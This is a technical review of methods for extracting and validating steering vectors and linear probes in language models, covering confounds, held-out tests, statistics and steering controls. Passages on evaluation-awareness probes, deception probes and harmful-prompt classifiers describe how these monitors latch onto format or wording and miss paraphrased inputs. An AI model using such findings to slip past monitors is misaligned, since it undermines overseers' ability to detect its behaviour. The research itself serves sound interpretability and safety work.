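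Yuan and Vlachos built a steering vector from 100 contradiction questions that the model answered correctly after seeing worked examples and 100 that it got wrong. They subtracted the average activation of the failures from that of the successes. Using only contradiction questions kept the content of the two groups similar, but every success ended in the word "contradiction" and every failure in "entailment", so the vector also contained the difference between the labels.

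Adding the vector at layer 13 of 16 raised accuracy on contradiction questions to 100 per cent. There were no new errors on other questions, but only because Yuan and Vlachos didn't steer on those. Their test for a label effect, Cross-Rule Transfer, removes this restriction:

1. Find related questions that use the same labels and that the model already answers with at least 95 per cent accuracy.
2. Steer on all of them.
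3. Measure the accuracy and count how often the model wrongly gives the target label. Use McNemar's test, which compares the same questions before and after, to check whether the change could be due to chance.
4. If accuracy stays at 95 per cent or more, classify the vector as a general repair. If accuracy falls significantly and the target label accounts for most of the errors, classify the vector as a label override.

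On 500 entailment questions, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent. The model answered "contradiction" 298 times, up from twice. A vector based on the first principal component lowered accuracy to 44.2 per cent. A vector from failures on MNLI, a dataset of more natural sentences, lowered it to 35.4 per cent on questions the model had previously mastered.

Yuan and Vlachos ran several controls:

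- Adding a constant to the target label's logit gave the same accuracy as steering, both on the original task and on three other reasoning benchmarks. On one of these, accuracy was 50 per cent before and after steering, but the model had switched from answering "entailment" every time to answering "contradiction" every time.
- Steering only at the final label token gave the full repair. Steering only during the written reasoning before it had no effect.
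- Random vectors of the same length did not change the answers, nor did vectors at right angles to the original.
- Steering at layer 2 raised accuracy only from 63 to 79 per cent and caused 3,465 new errors.
- They fitted a linear map from the Llama model's activations to those of a larger Qwen model and used it to transfer the vector. Accuracy there rose from 6 to 97 per cent, whereas a random map achieved nothing.
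- A vector built after randomly shuffling the successes and failures also "repaired" every contradiction.

The fall in accuracy alone does not show that the vector represents a label, because even a perfect direction for contradiction might make the model answer "contradiction" to entailment questions. Steering adds the direction whatever the question contains. Cross-Rule Transfer refutes the claim that the vector repairs the model's reasoning, but it can't show whether the vector represents the concept of contradiction or the word "contradiction". The final-token control is better evidence on that point, since an improvement in reasoning should not depend entirely on the last word.

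The full test also covers only one small model. The Qwen model answered only 45 per cent of the entailment questions correctly without steering, so it fails the first step. The main results come from a late layer, whose activations are close to the output, so a vector from the middle of a larger model could behave differently. Yuan and Vlachos also did not measure the cosine between the vector and the difference between the two labels' output directions, a direct check that is possible in any open-weight model.

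Their results for weaker steering are also hard to reconcile. They write that no strength restores accuracy on contradictions without damaging it on entailment, but a table lists 100 per cent accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1. They describe those figures in an appendix as accuracy on contradictions, yet the table's unsteered baseline of 69.6 per cent covers both kinds of question. The collapse is therefore clear only at 1.5, the strength they selected.

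For credibility pairs that end in "reliable" or "unreliable", we could similarly ask the model whether a bridge with a cracked pillar is reliable. If steering towards credible sources changes that answer too, the direction probably contains the "reliable"/"unreliable" label.

### Crossing the property with the confound

The simplest remedy for a known confound is to reverse it in half of the pairs, for example by making the credible text the longer one in 15 pairs out of 30. In a small dataset, an exact split is better than random assignment. If the confound is twice as strong as the property, random assignment typically leaves a confound component 2/√30, or about 0.37, times as large as the property's after averaging. An exact split cancels the confound completely, provided it is equally strong in both halves.

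A two-by-two design uses all four combinations for each topic:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | A surveyor says the tunnel is safe. | A surveyor in a blue coat who came by on Tuesday says the tunnel is safe. |
| Unreliable | A prankster says the tunnel is safe. | A prankster in a blue coat who came by on Tuesday says the tunnel is safe. |

Let CS be the average activation of the credible short texts, UL that of the unreliable long ones, and so on. The two effects are

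credibility = ½[(CS − US) + (CL − UL)]

length = ½[(CL − CS) + (UL − US)]

If a dataset contains only short credible texts (CS) and long unreliable ones (UL), the extracted direction is CS − UL, which is exactly the credibility vector minus the length vector. Adding short unreliable texts (US) and long credible ones (CL) makes it possible to separate the two. Comparing CS − US with CL − UL also shows whether the credibility direction changes with length.

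Crossing credibility with one confound doubles the number of texts needed per topic from two to four. Each further confound doubles it again, so three confounds require 16. Some combinations are also hard to write naturally, such as a rumour in the format of a journal abstract.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines what probes for evaluation awareness detect. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers often train probes for it on benchmark questions and chat messages, which also differ in format. Devbunova trained one probe this way on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 1,076 prompts of each kind, and another on all four combinations of purpose and format. For the two extra combinations, she used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as conversational tests and had a language model rewrite ordinary chat requests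 as benchmark questions.

The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

| Training data | Tests in benchmark format | Tests in conversational format | Ordinary requests | Ordinary requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks against chat | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four combinations | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The usual probe classified prompts almost perfectly by format, regardless of their purpose. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and chat messages used for training. Formal tone doesn't explain it either, because the probe classified almost none of the requests as tests when they were rewritten in academic language without a benchmark layout. The result was nearly the same at the other layers she reports.

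It is less certain that the second probe learned to recognise tests. All its ordinary requests, including the rewritten ones, came from one collection of chats, so it could have learned what people tend to ask there. Devbunova tested it on new prompts from the same four sets, which would not reveal this. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from safety benchmarks as tests, although those prompts are tests too.

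Models can also rely on format when they classify prompts themselves. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight models to classify Devbunova's crossed prompts. A nine-billion-parameter Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.676 on an earlier set of chat transcripts but 0.508 on the crossed prompts, where chance is 0.5. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.644 to 0.491.

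Deception probes have similar problems. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 of them and found that the design of the system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in their performance. *Position* (2026) reports that existing probes often flag harmless sarcasm and recitation as deceptive.

To train a better lie detector, von Klinski and colleagues added questions that the model was told to answer incorrectly. The true answer to these questions is both disobedient and unlikely, so the probe can't use compliance or likelihood as a substitute for truth. The probe had an AUROC of 1.00 on their tests for both confounds, as expected given its training.

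A harder test placed true and false answers after the same instruction to play a persona, such as a conspiracy theorist. The new probe scored 0.976, and the earlier probes ranged from 0.325 to 0.901. In one Gemma model, however, an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all the confound tests but only 0.171 on the persona test. It must have tracked some feature that the confound tests had not varied independently of truth.

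### Measuring and removing the confound's direction

If the pairs already exist, a researcher can estimate the confound's direction separately and measure its cosine with the property's direction. For length, she could compare long and short versions of the tunnel sentences, with equal numbers of surveyors and pranksters in each group. If the true directions for credibility and length are at right angles, a cosine of 0.71 means that length contributes as much as credibility to the limit direction, and 0.45 means that it contributes half as much.

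Noise lowers this cosine, so a low value from 20 noisy pairs doesn't rule out that the direction has captured something else. It also helps to measure the cosine with an unrelated direction, such as one for weekdays, as a baseline, because unrelated directions in a language model may overlap more than random vectors do.

To project out a confound with unit direction u, the researcher subtracts its component from the property's direction v:

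v′ = v − (v·u)u

In the first section's example, v was (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the second number tracked brevity, so u is (0, 1, 0). Projecting u out of v leaves (0.8, 0, 0), which points along credibility alone. Projection also worked well on real data in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. Removing a topic direction calculated from the true topic labels raised the steering score on the skewed data from 0.306 to 0.583. The paper's own method, which doesn't need topic labels, reached 0.543.

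Projecting out u also removes part of the property if the property has a component along u. If the cosine between the true property and u is a, the projected direction has a cosine of only √(1 − a²) with the property, even with a perfect estimate of u. The table compares this with leaving the confound in.

| Cosine between property and confound | Not projected, confound half as strong as the property | Not projected, confound twice as strong | Projected |
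|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

At a cosine of 0.6, projection does clear harm if the confound is weak and makes almost no difference if it is strong. Credibility and hedging could easily overlap this much, since a model may represent doubt about a source and doubt in the wording in partly the same way. Credibility and length probably overlap less. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several earlier papers suggesting that linear removal methods also remove information needed for the task.

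The overlap can also come from a bad estimate of u. If the hedged texts used to find the hedging direction also cite worse sources, the direction will contain credibility, and subtracting it will remove credibility.

If every credible text in a dataset is short and every unreliable one is long, removing length from the activations also removes the difference in means between credible and unreliable texts. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a concept is undetectable by any linear classifier if and only if all its classes have the same average activation. Removing length therefore means giving short and long texts the same average, and in this dataset those are also the credible and unreliable texts. The researcher needs additional texts in which length and credibility vary separately.

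Removing several confounds together is safer than removing them one at a time, because subtracting one direction can restore part of another that overlaps with it. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) projects each factor's vector away from all the others at once, including a weekday placebo, and scales the result back to length one. This rescaling amplifies noise when little of the vector remains. If the overlap was 0.9, only 0.44 of the length remains, and scaling it back up makes the remaining noise 2.3 times as large.

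### Shuffled labels and sparse autoencoders

Shuffling labels shows whether a direction contains more than noise. For contrast pairs, the researcher randomly chooses which side of each pair counts as positive, recomputes the average difference vector, and repeats this many times. If ρ is 0.1, the real average of 30 difference vectors is about 0.36 times as long as a single one, compared with about 0.18 for a shuffled average. This test needs no new texts or model runs, but it can't detect confounds. Swapping the sides scrambles text length along with credibility, so a direction that represents only text length would also pass.

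Yuan and Vlachos suggest that the shuffled vector in the contradiction experiment worked because success and the label coincided so closely that shuffling still produced the label direction. This explanation seems incomplete, since fully shuffling 100 successes and 100 failures would mix the two labels almost equally in each group. The remaining label difference would typically be about 7 per cent as long as the original and could point either way.

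However, they scale vectors to length one before steering, so a small leftover difference could have a strong effect if the label is the main difference between the activations. Researchers who use this control should run many shuffles and report the vectors' lengths before scaling.

Sparse autoencoders can filter a direction feature by feature. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep only the features whose average activity differs most between the two sides of the contrastive dataset. They then rebuild the activations from those features and compute the direction from the rebuilt activations.

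Zhao and colleagues tested this filtering on six behaviours in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, with four choices for the number of features to keep. They defined the success rate as the increase in the share of outputs showing the behaviour. The difference in means averaged 19.7 per cent across the six behaviours without filtering and between 19.0 and 23.3 per cent with it. For linear probes, filtering lowered the average at every setting, from 17.3 per cent to between 12.3 and 16.3. The paper emphasises the best setting for each behaviour, which looks better, but with 50 prompts per behaviour, a single prompt changes a success rate by two points.

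Filtering may reduce noise, but it is not designed to remove confounds. It keeps features that differ strongly between the two sides of the dataset, so if all the rumours are longer, it would keep a feature for length. The method also requires an autoencoder trained on the same model.

An autoencoder may be more useful for finding confounds that nobody has thought of, but applying it directly to a finished steering vector gives misleading results. When Mayne and colleagues applied one to the corrigibility vector in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the two most active features had values of 95.0 and 36.3. A vector of zeros gave 89.1 and 35.9 for the same features, so most of that activity came from constants built into the autoencoder.

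The autoencoder also can't assign negative values to features, although 51 per cent of the features active on the corrigibility pairs were more active on the negative examples. Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the activations for the positive and negative examples separately, then subtracting. This takes two decompositions per pair and adds the autoencoder's errors from both. If features for programming appeared among the largest differences, a researcher could write corrigibility pairs with and without programming to see whether the direction changes.

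## What held-out pairs can and cannot show

A direction almost always separates the pairs that produced it, because the noise in each of those pairs is part of the average. Held-out pairs give a fairer test. The researcher projects both sides of each held-out pair onto the direction and counts the pairs in which the positive side scores higher. Guessing would get half the pairs right on average.

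The gap between the two scores is also worth recording. Under the assumptions behind the formula for n pairs, the ratio of the average gap on held-out pairs to the average gap on the original pairs is about equal to the cosine the formula gives for two separate samples of n pairs. With 30 pairs and a ρ of 0.1, this ratio is 0.77, so noise alone explains a gap that is about a quarter smaller on held-out pairs. A much larger drop suggests that the held-out pairs differ systematically from the original ones.

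### Ranking pairs and classifying single texts

Ranking the two sides of a pair is easier than deciding whether a single text is credible. Both sides share a topic, so whatever the topic adds to their scores cancels. Suppose credible texts score 2 points higher on average, topics shift scores up or down with a standard deviation of 3, and each text has its own noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the shifts and the noise are normally distributed, the same direction gives these results:

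| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Rank the two sides of a pair | 92% |
| Rank a credible text above an unreliable one on another topic | 67% |
| Classify a single text with the best possible cut-off | 62% |

The middle row corresponds to the AUROC. A cut-off must also suit the new texts. If every text in a new collection scored 3 points higher, both kinds of ranking would stay the same, but the old cut-off would classify 74 per cent of the unreliable texts as credible.

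*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports this problem with probes for harmful requests. A cut-off set on one dataset did not transfer to another, and on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A researcher who wants to score unfamiliar news articles therefore needs to test on single articles, using a cut-off chosen on other articles. Accuracy on pairs is enough only if she always compares two versions of the same text.

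### What a small test set can establish

If a direction ranks all n held-out pairs correctly, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95 per cent interval for its true accuracy runs from L to 1, where L is the accuracy at which a perfect result would occur 2.5 per cent of the time. So Lⁿ = 0.025, which gives L = 0.025^(1/n). For the imperfect results in the table, the same method needs a short computer calculation.

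| Correct pairs | 95 per cent interval for the true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 0.54 to 1 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.44 to 0.97 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.69 to 1 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.83 to 1 |
| 72 of 72 | 0.95 to 1 |

Getting six out of six held-out pairs right is good evidence that a direction does better than guessing, which would produce that result once in 64 attempts. It is still weak evidence of high accuracy, because a direction that is right 60 per cent of the time would get all six right about 5 per cent of the time. To support a claim of at least 0.95 accuracy, a direction must get 72 pairs right with no errors, and many of these datasets contain fewer pairs than that.

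The usual textbook interval fails when every pair is correct, because its standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the observed accuracy and n is the number of pairs, and this is then zero. Six correct pairs out of six would seem to prove perfect accuracy. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson score interval or a Bayesian interval for small test sets. The Wilson interval is slightly less cautious than the exact interval, with lower limits of 0.61 for 6 of 6 and 0.84 for 20 of 20.

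All these intervals assume independent pairs. If 20 held-out pairs cover only five topics, and the four pairs on each topic always succeed or fail together, 20 successes out of 20 are no more informative than 5 out of 5, which has a lower limit of 0.48. Held-out pairs, like training pairs, should therefore cover many topics, and no topic should appear in both sets.

### Choosing the layer on the test pairs

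Many researchers extract a direction at every layer, test them all on the held-out pairs and report the best one. The pairs are then no longer held out, because they were used to choose the layer. A direction that performs at chance gets 8 or more of 10 pairs right with probability 56/1,024, or 0.055. If results were independent across the layers of a 32-layer model, the chance of at least one such score would be 1 − (1 − 0.055)³², or about 0.83.

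Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their results aren't independent and the true probability is lower. If the 32 layers behaved like four independent ones, it would be 0.20. More test pairs also lower it. With 20 pairs, the chance that a direction that performs at chance level reaches 80 per cent in at least one layer is 0.17, even if all 32 layers are independent.

The cleanest solution is to choose the layer using a third group of pairs, but a small dataset rarely has enough pairs for this. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) avoids the problem in its main spam-detection tests by using layer 20 of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, which earlier work had found to be the best. Another option is to hold out each topic in turn, choose the layer and extract the direction using the other topics, and test on the held-out topic. Every topic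 is then used to test a slightly different direction, so the result describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer.

If somebody has already searched the layers, a randomisation test can show how much of the score the search could have produced:

1. Swap the positive and negative sides in a random selection of training and test pairs, using the same swaps at every layer.
2. Extract the directions again and record the best test score at any layer.
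3. Repeat about 1,000 times and count how often this score matches or beats the real one.

The test takes the similarity between layers into account automatically but, like the label shuffling in the previous section, it can't detect confounds.

Even a random direction can score well on ten held-out pairs. Its cosine with the limit direction is tiny but, whether positive or negative, shifts every pair's score the same way. If the cosine between any two difference vectors, ρ, were 0.5, a random direction would be equally likely to get any number of pairs right from 0 to 10, so one in eleven would get a perfect score. At a ρ of 0.1, a random direction would get 8 or more right about 11 per cent of the time, twice as often as guessing independently on each pair. It is worth scoring a few hundred random directions on the same pairs before taking a high count as evidence for a particular direction.

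### From new items to new tasks

Held-out pairs can resemble the training pairs closely or hardly at all. Suppose a researcher trained on pairs like "According to a botany journal, the grass on Orrin Island turns purple in autumn", with "a gossip magazine" on the unreliable side. She could test the direction at five distances:

| What is new | Example, credible / unreliable | What a failure can expose |
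|---|---|---|
| Items | According to a botany journal / a gossip magazine, the moss on Orrin Island turns red in spring. | Noise from the particular training pairs |
| Topics | According to an engineering journal / a gossip magazine, the Varn bridge needs new cables. | Dependence on words about plants |
| Templates | An engineering journal / A gossip magazine has reported that the Varn bridge needs new cables. | Effects of "According to" and its sentence structure |
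| Wording of the property | An inspector who climbed / who never saw the Varn bridge says it needs new cables. | Dependence on types of publication, or on words such as "journal" |
| Task | The model reads a long report by the inspector / by a prankster and advises whether to close the bridge. | Dependence on short statements, or on what the model is about to do |

A new set of pairs can expose a confound only if the confound and the property don't vary together in it. If the unreliable side is longer in all five rows, a direction for length will pass every test in the table.

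In the made-up activations from the first section, credibility contributed (4, 0, 0) to each pair and brevity contributed (0, 3, 0), so a new pair from the same template has a difference vector of about (4, 3, 0). A direction that represents only brevity, (0, 1, 0), scores the credible side about 3 points higher. It therefore ranks every such pair correctly as long as the noise is small, even though it doesn't represent credibility at all.

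Now the researcher writes pairs in which the credible side is longer, with difference vectors of about (4, −3, 0). The brevity direction gets them all wrong. The direction she extracted, (0.8, 0.6, 0), still gets them all right, so the count of correct pairs doesn't show that its gap has fallen from 5 points to 1.4. Credibility contributed 3.2 points to the original gap (half the sum of the two gaps), and brevity contributed 1.8 (half their difference).

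### Where high accuracy fell

Most published tests at these distances use classifiers trained on hundreds or thousands of single texts, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does with a few dozen pairs. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) come closest to a controlled comparison in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions in four open-weight models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. To change the style alone, they had a language model rewrite 500 questions and answers in four styles, including clinical shorthand and internet slang. A simple difference in means worked about as well as their trained classifier.

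| Change from the training data | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Other medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Other writing styles | 0.10 |
| Questions from a second exam collection | 0.12 |
| Questions from a third exam collection | 0.21 |

Mishra and colleagues rewrote questions from the third collection in the format of the training questions and found that the difference in format did not explain the larger fall. They suggest that the probe's signal depends partly on the structure of the dataset. The comparison slightly favours the writing styles, because they chose the best layer for each style using the evaluation questions but kept the layer fixed for the other collections. This probably matters little, since several layers typically performed about as well as the best one.

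Changing the wording can hurt performance much more than this. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes classified held-out statements of the same kind almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the AUROC at layers 4 to 10 was about 0, meaning that the probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones.

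A direction for whether the city and country belong together would produce this result, because the two match in true statements without "not" and in false statements with it. More held-out statements of the original kind could never reveal the error, since in those statements the city and country match whenever the statement is true, and only then. Probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement, but accuracy on the original kind was near perfect at both early and middle layers, so it would not have helped in choosing between them. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe, but it uses one layer per model, and the layer clearly matters too.

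Poulis and colleagues also changed the template by putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple factual statements, the directions extracted with and without this question were almost at right angles. Probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy at some layers when tested on activations recorded with it.

A failure on a new task is harder to interpret, because the model may not represent the relevant information or the direction may have missed it. A probe trained on statements that count how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of 0.57 when the statements listed five cities. A new probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the information was there and the first probe had missed it. Extracting a new direction on the new task is therefore a useful check before attributing a failure to either the direction or the model.

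Large datasets have the same weakness. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts. The AUROC was 0.997 on held-out prompts from collections used in training, but 0.912 on collections left out of training one at a time. Many collections contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could succeed by recognising the collection. Some of the drop may arise because the second figure pools scores from separately trained probes, whose overall levels can differ. But accuracy also fell clearly on collections that contained both kinds of prompt.

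Contrast pairs prevent this shortcut, since every template appears on both sides. They don't prevent a probe from relying on words that always differ within the template. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested for that in *False Sense of Security*. They kept the sentence patterns of malicious prompts and removed the harm, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A classifier for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had been 99.5 per cent accurate on held-out prompts, but it labelled only 20.6 per cent of the rewritten prompts harmless. After GPT-4o paraphrased them to change the sentence pattern, the classifier labelled 96 per cent harmless.

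The models had between 4 and 72 billion parameters, and the largest ones were no safer. On malicious prompts from unfamiliar collections, accuracy was below 45 per cent for every model, even though it exceeded 98 per cent on held-out prompts from the training collections. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was also usually more than 95 per cent accurate on the training collections.

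Both checks are easy to adapt to credibility. A researcher can train a classifier on word counts from the same training pairs and test it on the same held-out pairs. If it scores as well as the direction, the held-out score is no evidence that the direction represents more than vocabulary. She can also write pairs that mention the sources without attributing the claim to them. One sentence could be "A botany journal lay on the table while the grass on Orrin Island turned purple", and the other could replace the journal with a gossip magazine. A direction for the credibility of the claim should give both sentences similar scores.

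### Perfect separation at every layer

Steering Arena, a public competition that Soham Padia launched in 2026, shows how little one can conclude from a perfect held-out score. Padia trained a classifier on 135 pairs of responses about values such as fairness and privacy, and used its weights as a "pro-human" direction in OLMo-3-32B, a 64-layer open-weight model. Participants try to write short texts that move the model's activations along this direction. Padia later found that the difference-in-means direction from the same pairs behaved much like the classifier's.

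Held-out separation was 1.000 at every layer he tested (16, 24, 32, 40 and 48). If he had held out a fifth of the pairs, 27 correct out of 27 would give a lower limit of 0.87. A more serious problem is that the held-out pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs. In many of them, the kind response takes action and the other avoids it. According to Steering Arena's list of limitations, the difference between action and inaction alone separates the training pairs with a score of 0.84.

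Padia therefore checked for confounds separately. The direction had a cosine of about zero with directions for sentiment and length, as expected, since he had projected both out when he built it. Its cosine with a direction for taking action was 0.15. He also wrote six pairs in which both sides are equally active, such as confronting an issue directly while treating everyone with respect, or while humiliating them publicly. The kind side scored higher on the direction in all six pairs, with a gap about 74 per cent as large as on the training pairs.

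These six pairs are more informative than the perfect scores because a direction that represented only action should have done no better than chance on them. But the lower confidence limit for 6 of 6 is 0.54, and words like "respect" and "humiliate" differ in more than their effect on people. The smaller gap could mean that action contributed to the original gap, although some shrinkage is normal on any new pairs.

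The layers that looked identical on held-out pairs behaved very differently when Padia added the direction to the activations while the model generated text. Steering worked well at layer 24. At layer 32 it worked at moderate strength but became unstable or reversed at higher strength, and at layers 40 and 48 it did almost nothing. His explanation is that information can remain readable in later layers even when changing it there no longer affects what the model computes. He ran only limited steering checks, and human ratings of the outputs were unfinished when he described the checks.

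Other evidence does connect separation with steering. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures the distance between positive and negative activations along the difference in means, in units of their standard deviation, and finds that steering works better with datasets that have greater separation. That study compares 36 datasets at one layer, whereas Padia compared layers using one dataset. Its measure also keeps rising after accuracy reaches its maximum. If the projections are normally distributed, a separation of 4 standard deviations gives an AUROC of 0.998, so several layers with AUROCs of 1.000 could still differ greatly in separation.

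Padia's direction was also lopsided. Steering towards kindness reliably made the text kinder, but steering the other way rarely made it callous and sometimes made it more considerate. A held-out pair can't show whether steering works both ways, because ranking the kind response above the cruel one is the same result as ranking the cruel one below it.

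## Testing the direction by steering

Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model does, which held-out pairs cannot show, however many there are. The test needs controls because adding any long enough vector to a model's activations will change its output.

### One question, with and without steering

For multiple-choice questions, the usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the target answer minus the logit of the other answer. One example question in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* offers "100 dollars after a week" as option A and "10 dollars right now" as option B. The behaviour is a preference for small immediate rewards, so B is the target. With made-up logits, the results might be:

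| Steering | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector subtracted | 14.4 | 11.8 | −2.6 |
| None | 14.0 | 12.5 | −1.5 |
| Vector added | 13.2 | 13.6 | 0.4 |

Adding the vector raises the logit difference by 1.9. This multiplies the odds of B against A by e^1.9, or about 6.7, and raises the probability of B from 18 to 60 per cent, counting only these two answers. If the logit difference had fallen, the question would have counted towards the anti-steerable share. The logit difference can rise without changing the model's answer. If it goes from −5 to −3, for example, B becomes more likely but the model still picks A.

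Adding the vector raises the logit difference by 1.9, but subtracting it lowers the difference by only 1.1. The part of the effect that reverses with the vector's sign is 1.5, half the distance between the two results. The remaining 0.4 favours B whether the vector is added or subtracted, perhaps because any disturbance at that layer does. A researcher who only added the vector would have attributed all 1.9 to the direction.

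The logit difference also depends only on the two answers, so it can improve while the model's writing becomes incoherent. When Bas and Novak steered free text, a judge model rated the relevance of the answers at 44 out of 100, compared with 79 and 82 when they prompted two models for the same behaviours. As the steering coefficient increased, the behaviour grew stronger and then weakened, while coherence fell throughout. Anyone who plans to steer free text should therefore also evaluate the generated text at several steering strengths.

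### The procedure and its controls

1. Divide the topics into three groups, one for extracting the direction, one for choosing the layer and strength, and one for the final test. Tan and colleagues used 40, 10 and 50 per cent of their data for these purposes.
2. Choose the layer and strength on the second group, then keep them fixed.
3. Run every test input without steering, with the vector added and with it subtracted.
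4. Do the same with random vectors and with vectors from shuffled labels, all scaled to the length of the real one.
5. Report the effect on each input, for instance as a histogram, along with the mean, the anti-steerable share and the mean for each answer option.

Steering with a random vector of the same norm as the extracted one shows what a change of that size does in an arbitrary direction. One random vector is too few, since its effect could be unusually large or small. With 19 random vectors, an extracted vector that was no better than random would have the largest effect only one time in 20.

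Outperforming random vectors is still a weak test, because most of a random vector lies along axes on which the activations hardly vary, and later layers may respond weakly to changes along those axes. Vectors extracted with shuffled labels are a stricter control because they come from the same texts as the real direction.

After rescaling, however, shuffled vectors still point partly towards or away from the limit direction. If ρ is 0.1, the cosine between them typically has a size of about 0.32 (the square root of ρ), compared with 0.88 for the real direction from 30 pairs. The effects of shuffled vectors should therefore scatter around zero and typically be about a third as large as the real effect, so a single shuffled vector can appear to steer successfully. Swapping the sides in exactly half of the pairs instead cancels what the pairs share and leaves only noise.

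Like the earlier test with shuffled labels, neither control can detect a confound.

### Why the mean is not enough

In 2024, Tan and colleagues showed that the average effect of steering can hide large differences between inputs. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 on 40 datasets and measured, for each input, the slope of the logit difference over steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The slopes formed a single cluster around a high value in the corrigibility dataset, but two clusters in some others, including the one on immediate rewards. In several datasets the slope was negative for nearly half the inputs, which means steering had the opposite of its intended effect on them.

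The anti-steerable shares that *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports, 29 to 43 per cent depending on the prompt format, should be compared with 50 per cent. That is the average share for random vectors, since a random vector and its opposite are equally likely. If the effects on individual inputs are normally distributed, each share corresponds to a ratio between the mean effect and its standard deviation:

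| Anti-steerable share | Mean effect divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 43% | 0.18 |
| 29% | 0.55 |
| 3% | 1.88 |

For a typical behaviour, the effect of steering varies between inputs by more than its average size. Even for the six behaviours that steered best, with mean effects between 2.1 and 3.2 logits, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 9.5 to 22.5 per cent of inputs.

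The share of anti-steerable inputs also depends on how researchers define them. Tan and colleagues call an input anti-steerable if its slope over all seven strengths is negative, whereas Braun compares one strength with no steering. An input that improves at moderate strength and collapses at high strength could therefore count as anti-steerable in one study but not the other.

### Partial transfer to other prompts

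Tan and colleagues also extracted vectors with a plain prompt and applied them after adding an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In other tests, the system prompt encouraged the behaviour and the user's message discouraged it, or the reverse. They point out that success on familiar prompts is weak evidence that a model represents a behaviour by a single direction everywhere, because any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region.

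Behaviours that steered well with familiar prompts usually steered well with the new ones. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average, the slopes were lower with the new prompts, especially in Qwen. The correlation doesn't measure this drop, since it would be unchanged if every slope fell by half.

Part of that drop may be because a behaviour is harder to steer under the new prompt with any vector. To separate this from poor transfer, Tan and colleagues divided the slope of the transferred vector by the slope of a vector extracted under the new prompt. If the slopes are 0.6 and 0.8, for instance, the transferred vector has 75 per cent of the new vector's effect.

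This ratio tended to be lower when the new prompt had changed the model's unsteered behaviour more, although the correlations were modest, at −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. This is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do. A credibility vector should therefore be tested on the prompts it will be used with, including any instruction to trust or doubt the source.

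Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a correlation of 0.77 for familiar prompts and 0.59 for new ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. However, both models received the same pairs for each behaviour, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the behaviour itself from the effect of the quality of its pairs.

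### Predicting success from the pairs

Two quantities that a researcher can compute before steering are related to how well it works. The first is directional agreement, which Braun measures as the mean cosine between each difference vector and the average of all the difference vectors. With a few dozen pairs, a better measure is ρ, estimated as before from pairs on different topics.

Dividing the length of the average difference vector by the typical length of a single one gives a quick approximation of the mean cosine between them. In Braun's data, the single vectors were about twice as long as their average for the behaviours that steered best, which puts the mean cosine at about 0.5 and ρ at about 0.25. For the behaviours that steered worst, they were more than four times as long, which puts the mean cosine below 0.25 and ρ below 0.06. By the formula for n pairs, a cosine of 0.95 with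 the limit direction would take about 28 pairs for the best behaviours and over 140 for the worst.

The second quantity is the separation of the two sides along the direction. It is the discriminability index d′, the gap between the average scores of the two sides divided by their standard deviation:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √[(σ₊² + σ₋²)/2]

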